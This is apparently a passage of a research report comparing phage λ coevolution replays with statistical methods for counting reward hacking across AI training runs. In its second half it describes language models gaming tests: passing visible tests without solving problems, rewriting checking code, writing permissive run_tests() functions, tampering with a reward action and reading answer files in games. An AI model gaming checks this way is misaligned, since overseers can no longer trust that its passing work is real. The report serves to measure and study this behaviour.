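If the phage needs to adapt to normal bacteria before it can evolve to use OmpF, giving it resistant bacteria from the start should make that less likely. Gupta and colleagues tested this with replay experiments. They also built phages that were one or two mutations short of using OmpF and grew them with resistant bacteria.

| Phage at the start | Bacteria at the start | Populations that evolved OmpF use |
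|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | Normal | 3 of 12 |
| Ancestral | Resistant | 0 of 12 |
| One or two mutations short | Resistant | 16 of 24 |

Resistant bacteria thus seem to hinder a phage that has not yet improved its *J* protein, but not one that is nearly able to use OmpF. The resistant strain was "leaky", meaning that some cells regained LamB by mutation, so the phage could survive on it.

The evidence that starting with resistant bacteria reduces the success rate is moderate. If the true rate were 25%, as estimated from the original 96 populations, the chance that all twelve populations started with resistant bacteria would fail is about 3% (0.75¹²). Comparing them with only the twelve controls gives weaker evidence. If the starting bacteria made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the controls about 11% of the time. Using the older data seems reasonable, since the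 conditions were almost the same and the replays ran for 31 days rather than 20. The competition experiments also support a reduction in the success rate.

An experiment this small is informative only because the novelty is fairly common. If it normally evolved in one population in twelve, as citrate use did, it would take 40 failures in a row to provide as much evidence as twelve do here. Each replay also took a month, whereas citrate use took about 15 years to appear.

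### Why most populations failed

When two species evolve together, replicate populations with the same ancestor can soon face different conditions. Bacteria are the most important part of the phage's environment, and chance partly determines which mutations the bacteria acquire and when.

Mutations in a transporter in the inner membrane gave the bacteria in this experiment a second possible defence. The phage's DNA enters the cell through this transporter, which normally imports the sugar mannose and is encoded by the genes *manX*, *manY* and *manZ*, known together as *manXYZ*. *Sustained coevolution of phage Lambda and Escherichia coli* (Burmeister, Sullivan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the bacteria evolve these mutations.

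A phage that attaches to OmpF still has to get its DNA through the inner membrane, so using OmpF helps little once the bacteria have evolved the second defence. Selection then favours changes in other phage proteins that help overcome this defence, and *J* stops accumulating the mutations needed to use OmpF. Meyer and colleagues explained many of the failures this way. The same bacterial mutations can also drive the phage extinct, as happened in some of Gupta and colleagues' replays.

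All the bacterial populations evolved *malT* mutations, so the phage's success depended on whether it could complete its set of *J* mutations before the second defence, mutations in *manY* or *manZ*, spread. Horwitz, Strobel and colleagues (2024), in *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host*, explain why the second defence tends to evolve later, which gives the phage time. The *malT* gene contains a repetitive sequence that mutates often, and losing the gene's function can save the cell a little energy, while mutations in *manY* and *manZ* are more harmful to the cell.

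If the second defence prevents the phage from evolving the new way in, populations that fail within 20 days should mostly go on failing. The replays with normal bacteria support this only weakly, with three successes in twelve after 31 days. If the phage's chances had stayed constant from day 9 onwards, about five of the twelve would have succeeded by day 31, and a result as low as three could easily occur by chance.

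### Making success more common

A better test is to hold back the second defence and see whether more phages succeed. Lahoud, Labador and colleagues came close to doing this by accident in *Combining Evolutionary Steering and Coevolutionary Phage Training to Generate Predictable Phage-Antibiotic Synergy* (2026). They were evolving λ as a model for phage therapy, the use of phages to treat bacterial infections, and added a low dose of the antibiotic erythromycin to some cultures.

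| Experiment | OmpF use without erythromycin | OmpF use with erythromycin |
|---|---|---|
| First, 21 days | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Second, 23 days | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The first result could easily have been chance, so the team repeated the experiment with more populations and recorded when each one succeeded. OmpF use evolved faster with erythromycin in a test that accounts for this timing (P = 0.041). Comparing only the final counts of 5 and 10 gives P = 0.09, so the effect is likely, but the experiment needs to be repeated again.

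Lahoud and colleagues also measured how common *manXYZ* mutants were among the bacteria at the end of the first experiment. These mutants were rarer in every population with erythromycin than in any population without it. This fits the idea that erythromycin gave the phage more time by slowing the second defence.

The measurements do not show that this happened, though. The team took them on day 21, so they do not show whether the mutants were also rare earlier, when the phage was acquiring its *J* mutations. On day 21, the mutants' frequency depended on the treatment rather than the outcome. The one successful population without erythromycin had more *manXYZ* mutants than the three unsuccessful populations with it. It is also unclear why erythromycin would hold these mutants back, since bacteria without *manY* or *manZ* were no more sensitive to it than normal ones. Counting the mutants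 daily in each population would show whether their spread predicts failure.

### A protein property that predicts success

The phage's starting genotype also affects its chances. Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022), in *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, reversed one mutation in a phage that could use OmpF, which removed that ability. The resulting phage was unstable, meaning it lost infectivity relatively quickly when kept without bacteria. They then selected for greater stability and obtained two versions that each differed from the unstable phage by one mutation.

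All six populations of the unstable phage evolved OmpF use within one or two days. The stable versions took six to ten days when they succeeded, and most of their populations had not succeeded when the experiment ended on day ten. Biologists often expect the opposite, because stable proteins can tolerate more mutations before they stop folding properly, which should make it easier for them to evolve new functions.

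To check that this was not peculiar to two mutations, Strobel and colleagues built more versions by changing one amino acid in the J protein. Seven of them grew well enough to test, with six populations each:

- The only unstable version evolved OmpF use in all six populations after one day.
- Four stable versions succeeded less often and took longer.
- One stable version never succeeded.
- One stable version succeeded within one or two days, about as fast as the unstable phages.

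DNA sequences explain most of this pattern, including the exception. The fast versions needed one more mutation to use OmpF, while the slow ones that succeeded needed two. In the slow versions, the extra mutation probably made J less stable again. Stability was therefore a good but imperfect guide to how many more mutations were needed. Horwitz and colleagues note that the number of mutations needed, the number of days and the share of successful populations were all correlated across these phages.

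Instability probably helps because it lets J fold into more than one shape. Genetically identical phages can then behave differently, with some using LamB and others OmpF. This cannot explain why 24 of the original populations succeeded and 72 did not, since all started with the same J protein. Differences in stability that evolved during the experiment might have contributed, but testing that would require measuring J's stability in phages from both successful and unsuccessful populations before OmpF use appeared.

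In *Bacteriophage Φ21's receptor-binding protein evolves new functions through destabilizing mutations*, Gerbino, Borin and colleagues (2024) studied a related phage whose *J* gene is 94% identical to that of λ. Within two weeks of evolving with *E. coli*, Φ21 could use two new receptors, first OmpC, which took a single mutation, and then OmpF. All six evolved phages they tested were less stable than their ancestor, but those that could use more receptors were not consistently less stable than the others. The results show that λ is not the only phage that evolves new functions through destabilizing mutations, but they do not show how often Φ21 would evolve the new abilities, because all six phages came from the same population.

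## Reward hacking counted across AI training runs

Researchers could count successes among 96 phage populations because flasks are cheap. Training runs cost far more, so few studies count how many of them end in reward hacking. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the end state of each of 20 runs, so readers can check how much the conclusion depends on how researchers classify the runs.

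### Ten runs with a penalty and ten without

The team rebuilt an earlier experiment in which a language model writes short programs. The model sees one test for each problem, and a program that passes it earns a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for length. Other tests are hidden and do not affect the reward. The model can exploit this by writing a program that passes the visible test without solving the problem, for example by returning the expected answer whatever the input.

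All 20 runs started from the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, and lasted 120 training steps. At each step the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Training can reinforce an exploit only after it has appeared among these answers, much as selection can act on a mutation only after it has occurred.

In ten of the runs, the reward also included a penalty for apparent cheating. After each answer, the software added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the reply "Yes". A classifier then used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability of cheating, ψ. The penalty was λψ, where λ is its weight. With λ = 10, a program that passed the visible test still received a negative reward if ψ was above about 0.1.

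Jiang and colleagues then tested each model on 60 other problems and sorted the runs into three categories:

- Collapsed runs pass the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems.
- Hacking runs pass the visible test much more often than they pass all the tests, with a gap of more than 30 percentage points.
- All other runs count as "alive and honest".

| Penalty weight | Hacking | Collapsed | Alive and honest |
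|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| λ = 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The seven hacking runs without the penalty passed the visible test on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on only one problem in 60. The seven honest runs with the penalty passed all the tests on 23% to 45% of problems.

Two runs were close to a cut-off. The only run without the penalty that was classed as honest passed the visible test on five problems and fully solved none of them, so it had nearly collapsed. One of the two hacking runs with the penalty had a gap of 20 problems, and would have been classed as honest with a gap of 18.

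A cut-off can separate runs that behave almost identically. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that could tamper with their reward through an action called "done". In one setting, four runs with different seeds chose this action in 5.9% to 6.1% of steps, yet a mechanical rule put one run in a different behaviour category from the other three. The paper does not treat these labels as evidence of what the agents had learned.

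### Is seven of ten different from two of ten?

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, starts from the assumption that the penalty made no difference. Nine of the 20 runs would then have hacked anyway, and chance alone decided how many of them were in each group. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20, all equally likely. The number of ways that put seven of the nine in the group without the penalty is

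C(10,7) × C(10,2) = 120 × 45 = 5,400,

where C(10,7) is the number of ways to choose seven runs from ten. Another 450 ways put eight there, and ten ways put all nine there. A split at least as uneven as the real one, in the same direction, therefore has a probability of 5,860/167,960, or 3.5%. An equally uneven split in the opposite direction has the same probability, so the two-sided P value is 0.070.

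This result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Although each model wrote programs for 60 problems, the test uses only 20 observations, one per training run. Programs from the same run are not independent, because a model that has learned an exploit uses it repeatedly. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of how much models vary when researchers retrain them, also treats the training run as the unit of analysis and never counts prompts or sampled answers as separate runs.

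The P value also depends on how the three collapsed runs are counted. The calculation above counts them as runs that did not hack. It is also reasonable to leave them out, because a model that passes almost no visible tests cannot be passing them dishonestly. A third option is to count them as failures of the same kind as hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran every experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* with ten seeds, and counted runs whose answers had degenerated in this third way.

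| Treatment of collapsed runs | Hacking, λ = 0 | Hacking, λ = 10 | Two-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not hacking | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.070 |
| Leave out | 7 of 8 | 2 of 9 | 0.015 |
| Count as hacking | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.020 |

The last row is equivalent to comparing the number of runs that ended honest, which was one of ten without the penalty and seven of ten with it. How the borderline runs are classified matters just as much. If the hacking run with the 20-problem gap had counted as honest, the first comparison would have been seven against one, with P = 0.020.

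All these versions favour the penalty by a wide margin, so it probably reduces hacking in this test. The experiment is too small for the exact P value to mean much. If the true rates were 70% and 20%, an experiment with ten runs per condition would reach P < 0.05 only about 43% of the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 18 runs per condition. Researchers should fix the rule for collapsed runs before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the verdict they want.

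### Collapse as a competing outcome

Medical statisticians call an event a competing outcome if it prevents the event of interest. A patient who dies in an accident, for example, can no longer develop cancer. Collapse is a competing outcome for reward hacking, as extinction was in some of the phage populations. *HackTrace* uses three categories for this reason. In another setting, runs without any penalty collapsed, and a rule based only on the gap labelled them honest because a model that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

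Excluding collapsed runs is safe only if the treatment doesn't affect which runs collapse. If a penalty caused the runs most prone to hacking to collapse, the remaining runs would show less hacking even though the penalty had taught none of them to solve problems. The collapse counts in the 20 runs, two and one, are too similar to suggest this but too small to rule it out.

The problem became obvious with longer training. In a larger experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harder programming problems with λ = 10 and compared two sources for the penalty: a version of the truthfulness question, and a classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes the program. They did ten runs with each, and by step 360 none of the 20 models cheated on any of the test problems. Applying the 5% rule to the published results for each run gives a different result.

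| Training step | Collapsed runs, truthfulness question | Collapsed runs, activity while writing |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 240 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 360 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Most models trained with the truthfulness question stopped writing programs altogether. The team suggests this happened because the penalty on honest programs grew larger than the reward for passing. It did not happen when the team refitted the same kind of classifier on better labels, so the question itself was not the cause.

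A collapsed run can also recover. With the other penalty, the run that had collapsed at step 120 produced no program in any of its 60 attempts at that step, but it passed the visible tests on 17% of problems at step 240 and 20% at step 360. A different run was the only one collapsed at steps 240 and 360. Unlike death, collapse may therefore only delay hacking, and a count at one step can fail to show this.

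The effect of chance on collapse varies between experiments, so researchers can't assume that all runs of an experiment will be affected equally. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, while none did on another task with the same eight seeds. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that in every setting where collapse occurred, runs with three different seeds collapsed at the same point in training.

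Weak training can also lower the count of reward hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking in some short runs, but notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A low count is reassuring only if the models learned the task.

### How long a run takes to start hacking

Whether a run has hacked by its last step depends on how long it lasts, just as whether a population in Avida had evolved EQU depended on the length of the run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) therefore studied the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

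In most of these runs, the prompt states that a function called run_tests() will check the model's program, but does not show that function. The exploit is to write a run_tests() that accepts a wrong program.

Eight training recipes had ten runs each on Qwen3-4B. All ten runs of a recipe received the problems in the same order, so they are close to replicate populations in a fixed environment. The onset of hacking still varied a great deal. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split the ten runs into two sets of five and used one set's median onset to predict the other's. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that put the problems most prone to hacking last. Part of this error arises because the median being predicted is itself imprecise, as it comes from only five runs.

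One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, probably because nearly all of its runs ended before hacking took over. The team assigned such runs the last step as their onset, so both sets would have had the same median. This convention leaves the median correct if more than half of the runs reach the threshold, but if fewer do, the median is just the step at which training stopped. Without this recipe, the average error is 27%.

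The training recipe strongly affected when hacking began. Hacking took over earlier when the model wrote more answers to each problem, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. Larger populations are likewise more likely to find rare mutations. Hacking also took over earlier when training started with the easiest problems than with many other problem orders.

How often a model hacked before training was a poor predictor of when it would reach the threshold, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each problem, and fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model. It predicted the median onset for the eight recipes with an average error of 11%, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. They then used it to choose four problem orders,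 which delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. A hacking count therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

### Which exploit wins

Several exploits may compete within a run, as beneficial mutations do in an asexual population. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined this competition in models trained on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. An exploit's chance of winning depended on how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. In five of the 12 main runs, the winning exploit was not the best on either measure.

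These factors resemble the supply of a mutation and its advantage, which together determined whether a *citT* mutation could spread in Lenski's flasks. As in the protein experiments, the count also depends on how narrowly researchers define the outcome. If several exploits are available, nearly every run may learn one of them, even if each particular exploit appears in only a few runs.

### Models that hack only after seeing examples

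Differences between models are separate from differences between runs of one model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model receives the puzzle and the code that checks the solution in separate files, and it can change both. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the check but does not solve the original puzzle.

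Only two of the eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The team then gave the other six a preliminary round of training on 15,599 worked solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions (fewer than 200) were hacks, which remained in the set because the team kept every solution that passed the check.

These models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Most then learned to hack within about 100 steps, but their hacking rates varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. The number of models that hack therefore depends on whether a rate of 10% or 15% counts as hacking.

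The examples acted like a potentiating mutation, since they made hacking more likely to take over later without making it common at first. In another test with three small models, the team kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. Hacking began earliest when 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks and latest when 5% were. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and hacking reached about 80% in every case. For the other two models, the lowest share also led to less hacking by the end.

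A model's history may also have shaped which exploit it learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, almost always rewrote the checking code. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without them, always changed the target number instead. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't show that the examples caused the difference.

The two-of-eight figure counts models that differ in size, design and earlier training, not replicate runs of one model. This is closer to testing eight bacterial strains in one flask each than to starting eight flasks from one clone. Estimating how likely a particular model is to hack requires several runs of that model.

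### The first hack in a series of games

Reward hacking can also begin after training has ended, while a model is in use. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with games that contain deliberate loopholes. In one experiment, models played ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered the earlier games. They also had access to files, one of which contained the answer, and reading that file counted as a hack.

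Three of the five models hacked in this setting, and the team recorded 20 series of ten games for each. The first hack often came only after several games. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games of the series.

These replicates are episodes rather than training runs, because the model's parameters never change. The series differ only through chance in what the model writes and in the games. Each series' history is the model's memory of earlier games. After the first hack, that memory includes where the answer is, which may be enough to explain why the model repeats the hack.

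Repeated hacks make the average number of hacks misleading, as jackpots did with the means in Luria and Delbrück's experiment. A model that finds the file in the second game may hack nine times, while one that finds it in the tenth can hack only once. Roth and colleagues therefore define the hack rate as the share of series with at least one hack, which is similar to the zero-class method.

### Two clusters of outcomes

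Similar splits occur when models learn ordinary abilities, which researchers have studied with many more replicates. AI developers have noticed that some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that this impression comes from training only one model of each size. They trained 80 to 250 models in each setting, each with a different seed.

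In one task, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. No model below a minimum size succeeded, so the chance of success rose abruptly from zero at that size.

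The clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so they are not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. They also appeared among 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose final layers the team had reset at random before further training. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others failed almost completely. Above 20%, all 80 learned the format. Because these versions shared most of their parameters at the start, they may have varied less than models trained from scratch.

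The closest parallel to an exploit comes from a grammar task. Models learned to turn statements into questions from training examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler rule based on word order. A model that learned the word-order rule could therefore score perfectly in training. In one setting, some of the 80 models scored 0% on new sentences that distinguished the rules, while others scored 80% to 100%, so the average score describes almost none of them.

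*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a similar effect over time. Across ten random starts for each of five model sizes, abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the internal pattern the task required.

If exploits behave the same way, training one run per model size can suggest a size threshold for hacking that doesn't exist. Suppose the chance of hacking is 20% in a small model, 40% in a medium one and 60% in a large one. If a developer trains each model once, there is a 29% chance that only the large one hacks (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6). The developer might then conclude that smaller models are safe, although one in five runs of the smallest would hack.

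The *HackTrace* results suggest that hacking forms clusters in some settings. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.5, five runs cheated on an average of 41% of the problems they passed, with a 95% interval from 1% to 80%. An interval that wide means the runs differed enormously, as one would expect if some cheated almost always and others almost never. In the 20 runs on short programs, the clusters were clear without the penalty but less clear with it, where the gaps ranged from 8 to 33 percentage points in eight of the ten runs.

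### How few replicates there are

Experiments with ten or more runs per condition still seem to be rare in research on reward hacking. The main examples are *HackTrace*, *SimHack* and the experiments of Wong and colleagues, all from 2026 and all using fairly small models trained to write programs. More typically, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used three seeds for a model with seven billion parameters in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, and cut some runs of a larger model short because of the cost. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which all five seeds moved towards hacking, a result compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

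In a related field, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of models and training data for harmful changes in behaviour, also with a single training run of each. Its uncertainty estimates account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, because repeating every combination would have cost too much.

Training runs take considerable computing time even for small models. One Qwen3-4B run in *SimHack* took about 49 chip-hours, split across four A100s, a chip widely used for AI training. Ten runs of one recipe take about 490 chip-hours, and the whole collection took about 9,000.

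Detecting small differences takes far more runs than detecting large ones. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated how many seeds are needed to compare two types of neural network by the share of runs that learn a task. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 93 seeds, and 5 points would take 369. Testing each trained model more thoroughly hardly helps when most of the variation is between runs.

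Existing experiments can detect when an intervention changes the outcome of most runs, but they provide little information about exploits that appear in only a few. If reward hacking appears in none of ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26%.

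## Restarting training from saved checkpoints: how far the replay test carries over

When an exploit appears in only a few training runs, restarting those runs from saved checkpoints could show whether something earlier had already made the exploit likely, much as replays did for citrate use and for learning in Avida. Researchers do not seem to have published a full replay of a reward hack yet, but they have restarted training from checkpoints for other purposes, and those experiments show what a replay would need.

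### A replay protocol for an exploit

Adapted to training runs, the procedure has five steps:

1. Save the full training state at fixed intervals in every run, before anyone knows which runs will hack.
2. Write down what counts as the exploit, how often a model must use it for the run to count as hacking, and a separate test for weak or failed versions.
3. Take several checkpoints from a run that hacked, all from before the exploit became common, and matching checkpoints from a few runs that did not hack.
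4. Restart training many times from each checkpoint with fresh randomness, and continue to the step at which the original run ended.
5. Compare the share of restarts that hack with the share expected if the exploit arose at a constant rate.

A checkpoint needs to save the optimizer's state as well as the model's parameters. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the training objective. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, point out that the next training step from two checkpoints with identical parameters can differ if these averages differ. When they slightly altered only the averages, training diverged about as much as when they altered the parameters.

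Reinforcement learning requires saving more state. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that run such training. When the system resumes a run, it restores the model, the optimizer, the step counter and the state of the process that generates answers. Where available, it also restores the random number generators and the position in the training data. It records each resumed run's parent run and the checkpoint it came from, as a biologist would label a revived sample.

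A checkpoint for a model with four billion parameters and two averages for each, stored at four bytes per number, takes up about 48 gigabytes. Five checkpoints from each of 40 runs would fill almost 10 terabytes, and most would come from runs that never hack. Researchers still need to keep them all because they can't know in advance which runs will hack. Lenski's laboratory froze samples of all twelve populations for the same reason.

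The test for weak forms matters because an exploit can be present long before it succeeds, and a record of successful hacks alone would date it too late. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which models tried to rewrite the tests within the first ten or so training steps. Most attempts failed because the models' own programs could not pass the rewritten tests either. The models went back to trying to solve the problems, and only later replaced the tests with print statements that always passed.

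Deng and colleagues counted an answer as a hack if it contained a harmful test function, even if the attempt failed or the program was correct. They considered a model-written test function harmful if it accepted a placeholder program that always returns 0, rejected a correct reference solution, or checked less than the real tests. In a replay, researchers could apply this kind of test to thousands of answers from each checkpoint. If none of 10,000 answers contains the exploit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its frequency. If 2% contain it, the exploit has already appeared, and restarts from that checkpoint measure how often it takes over.

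"Fresh randomness" can also mean either changing only which answers the model happens to write, with the training problems in their original order, or reshuffling the problems too. Reshuffling disturbs training more. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it made later updates differ almost three times as much as a tiny change to the checkpoint did, partly because it introduces new differences at every step. Since the order of problems strongly affects when hacking begins, a rise that appears only with the original order would suggest that particular upcoming problems matter.

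As a check, researchers should also restart with the original random numbers and see whether the original run recurs, though it often won't. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that training runs with the same seed still differed, because graphics processors do not always carry out operations in the same order. A restart that doesn't match the original run still counts as one more random restart, since a replay test needs variation anyway.

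Restarts from one checkpoint show how training can continue from that point, but they provide little evidence about the training recipe as a whole. Twenty restarts would give a poor estimate of how often new runs hack, because all twenty share the same training up to the checkpoint. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to interrupted training, counting all resumed segments of a run as one run.

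### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model 40 times for 1,000 steps each, and three runs hack (7.5%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 20%). In one of them, at least half of the answers are hacks from step 850 on. The developer restarts that run 20 times from each of five earlier checkpoints, for a total of 100 restarts.

| Checkpoint (step) | Restarts that hacked | Share | 95% interval | Number expected at a constant rate |
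|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% | 1.3 |
| 300 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% | 1.1 |
| 450 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% | 0.8 |
| 600 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% | 0.6 |
| 750 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that hacking can begin at any step with the same small probability, whatever has happened before. Since 37 of the 40 runs did not hack in 1,000 steps, the rate is

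r = −ln(37/40)/1,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ per step,

and a restart with L steps left hacks with probability 1 − e^(−rL). Later checkpoints leave less time, so a constant rate predicts slightly fewer hacks from them. The developer instead sees far more. The 33 restarts that hacked came from step 636 on average, compared with 450 for all 100. If a computer randomly reassigned the outcomes, as in the analysis of the citrate replays, it would produce an average that late less than once in a million tries.

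The largest change, from 2 of 20 to 11 of 20, is between steps 450 and 600. Fisher's exact test gives P = 0.006, or about 0.02 after correcting for having picked the largest of four gaps. The size of the rise is much less certain, with a rough 95% interval of 16 to 65 percentage points. The later rise from 11 to 17 could be chance (P = 0.08), and the first three checkpoints do not differ detectably.

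To locate the change more precisely, the developer could restart another 20 times from step 525, and then 20 times from the middle of whichever half contains the rise. These two rounds would narrow the interval from 150 steps to under 40 and use about as much compute as 19 full runs. This works best if the chance of hacking jumps at one point. If it climbs gradually, 20 restarts per checkpoint are too few to measure the increase accurately.

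The 100 restarts themselves use less compute than 100 new runs, because each covers only the remaining steps. They take 55,000 steps in total, equal to 55 full runs. A Qwen3-4B run took 49 chip-hours in *SimHack*, so the restarts would take about 2,700 chip-hours, compared with 4,900 for 100 new runs.

New runs would probably produce seven or eight more cases of hacking and narrow the interval for the overall rate to roughly 3% to 13%, but they would not show when the chance of hacking changed. A developer should use new runs to learn how common the exploit is and replays to find out what led to it.

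The example also gives a reason to replay runs that looked safe. Suppose all three hacking runs passed through a state like the one at step 600, with a 55% chance of hacking, and runs that never reach such a state almost never hack. Then about five or six of the 40 runs (3/0.55) should have reached that state, including two or three that never hacked. Those models might start hacking if the developer trained them a little longer. This inference is based on one replayed run, and the other two hacking runs may have reached the exploit differently.

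### What existing branching experiments show

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of examples. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final parameters. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they considered training stable from the branching point on.

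All but the smallest network were unstable at the start but became stable early in training. ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of training, and ResNet-50, a larger network trained on many more images, after 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this pattern by itself. To check, the team gave copies of two smaller networks the full training time regardless of when they branched, and the results barely changed. A replay of an exploit could include the same control by giving some late restarts extra steps.

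Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, later removed the continuing randomness to test how small a disturbance can matter. They copied a network, slightly changed one copy, and trained both on identical data in identical order. Early in training, changing a single parameter could send the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Networks that had already gone through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were far more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

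Models with similar overall error can behave very differently, so these results do not show that a run's outcome is settled early, or that most exploits are. Liu and colleagues altered the parameters of a small language model by about one part in 100,000. When they did this at step 2,000 of 5,000, the altered and unaltered copies had nearly equal average error after another 1,000 steps, but disagreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) about 27% of the time. The same change at step 4,000 led to disagreement 1% to 1.5% of the time. The sensitive periods came at different times with other seeds, so a replay with widely spaced checkpoints could miss one.

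Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much variety is lost when runs share part of their history. They branched small text models after different fractions of training and compared the disagreement between branches with that between fully independent runs. The share of disagreement lost was roughly

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training the runs have in common. Branching halfway loses about 63%, while branching after only 0.5% of training already loses about 8%. When they trained only LoRA adapters (small sets of additional parameters) after a late branch, the disagreement was another two to four times smaller. Replays should therefore train the same parameters as the original run, or they may understate the role of chance.

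This formula describes average disagreement about the next piece of text, so it can't predict how often an exploit appears. It does suggest that restarts from late checkpoints will tend to agree with each other, including on exploits. As with the Avida lineages, if a run was chosen because it hacked, the exploit is likely to appear more often in restarts from later checkpoints, so the timing of that rise is more informative than the fact that it occurs.

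*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) has the most careful design of these experiments. Truong trained small models to add numbers modulo 97 and chose 114 checkpoints by a rule fixed in advance. Truong then restarted training from each checkpoint three times with new random numbers, each time comparing an ordinary continuation with one in which a training setting was changed for 200 steps. Responses to the change varied much less between restarts from the same checkpoint than between checkpoints, with a reproducibility score of 0.93 out of 1 after 500 steps. A checkpoint's future behavior can therefore be a measurable property, at least in a tiny model.

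Truong then looked for a way to recognise it without restarting training. Fifteen measurements of a model's internal state helped to predict how checkpoints from the same run would differ in their response. When Truong used them to match checkpoints from different runs, they seemed to improve the matches by 16%, but 30% of placebo versions, with the measurements shuffled between runs, did as well or better. If the same is true of exploits, which nobody has tested, a developer could not find the two or three risky runs in the invented example by comparing their internal measurements with those of the replayed run, and would need restarts instead.

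### Equal scores, different prospects

The closest parallel to the citrate replays involves an ordinary ability, solving arithmetic word problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and gave each the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning on these problems. Two checkpoints started out solving 3.5% of them, but the best run from the first reached 8.5% and the best run from the second reached 55%. A best run depends partly on luck and on the number of runs, but the gap is large and the starting scores did not predict it, so the second checkpoint was potentiated in this report's sense.

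Mao and colleagues trained saved checkpoints with rewards for correct answers. An early checkpoint improved by an average of 0.4 percentage points over four runs, while one from the end of pretraining improved by 79.5 points, with all four runs ending above 60%. They also tried rewarding answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. This had little effect on checkpoints from before mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. Four of eight runs from the first mid-training checkpoint reached 59% to 77.5%.

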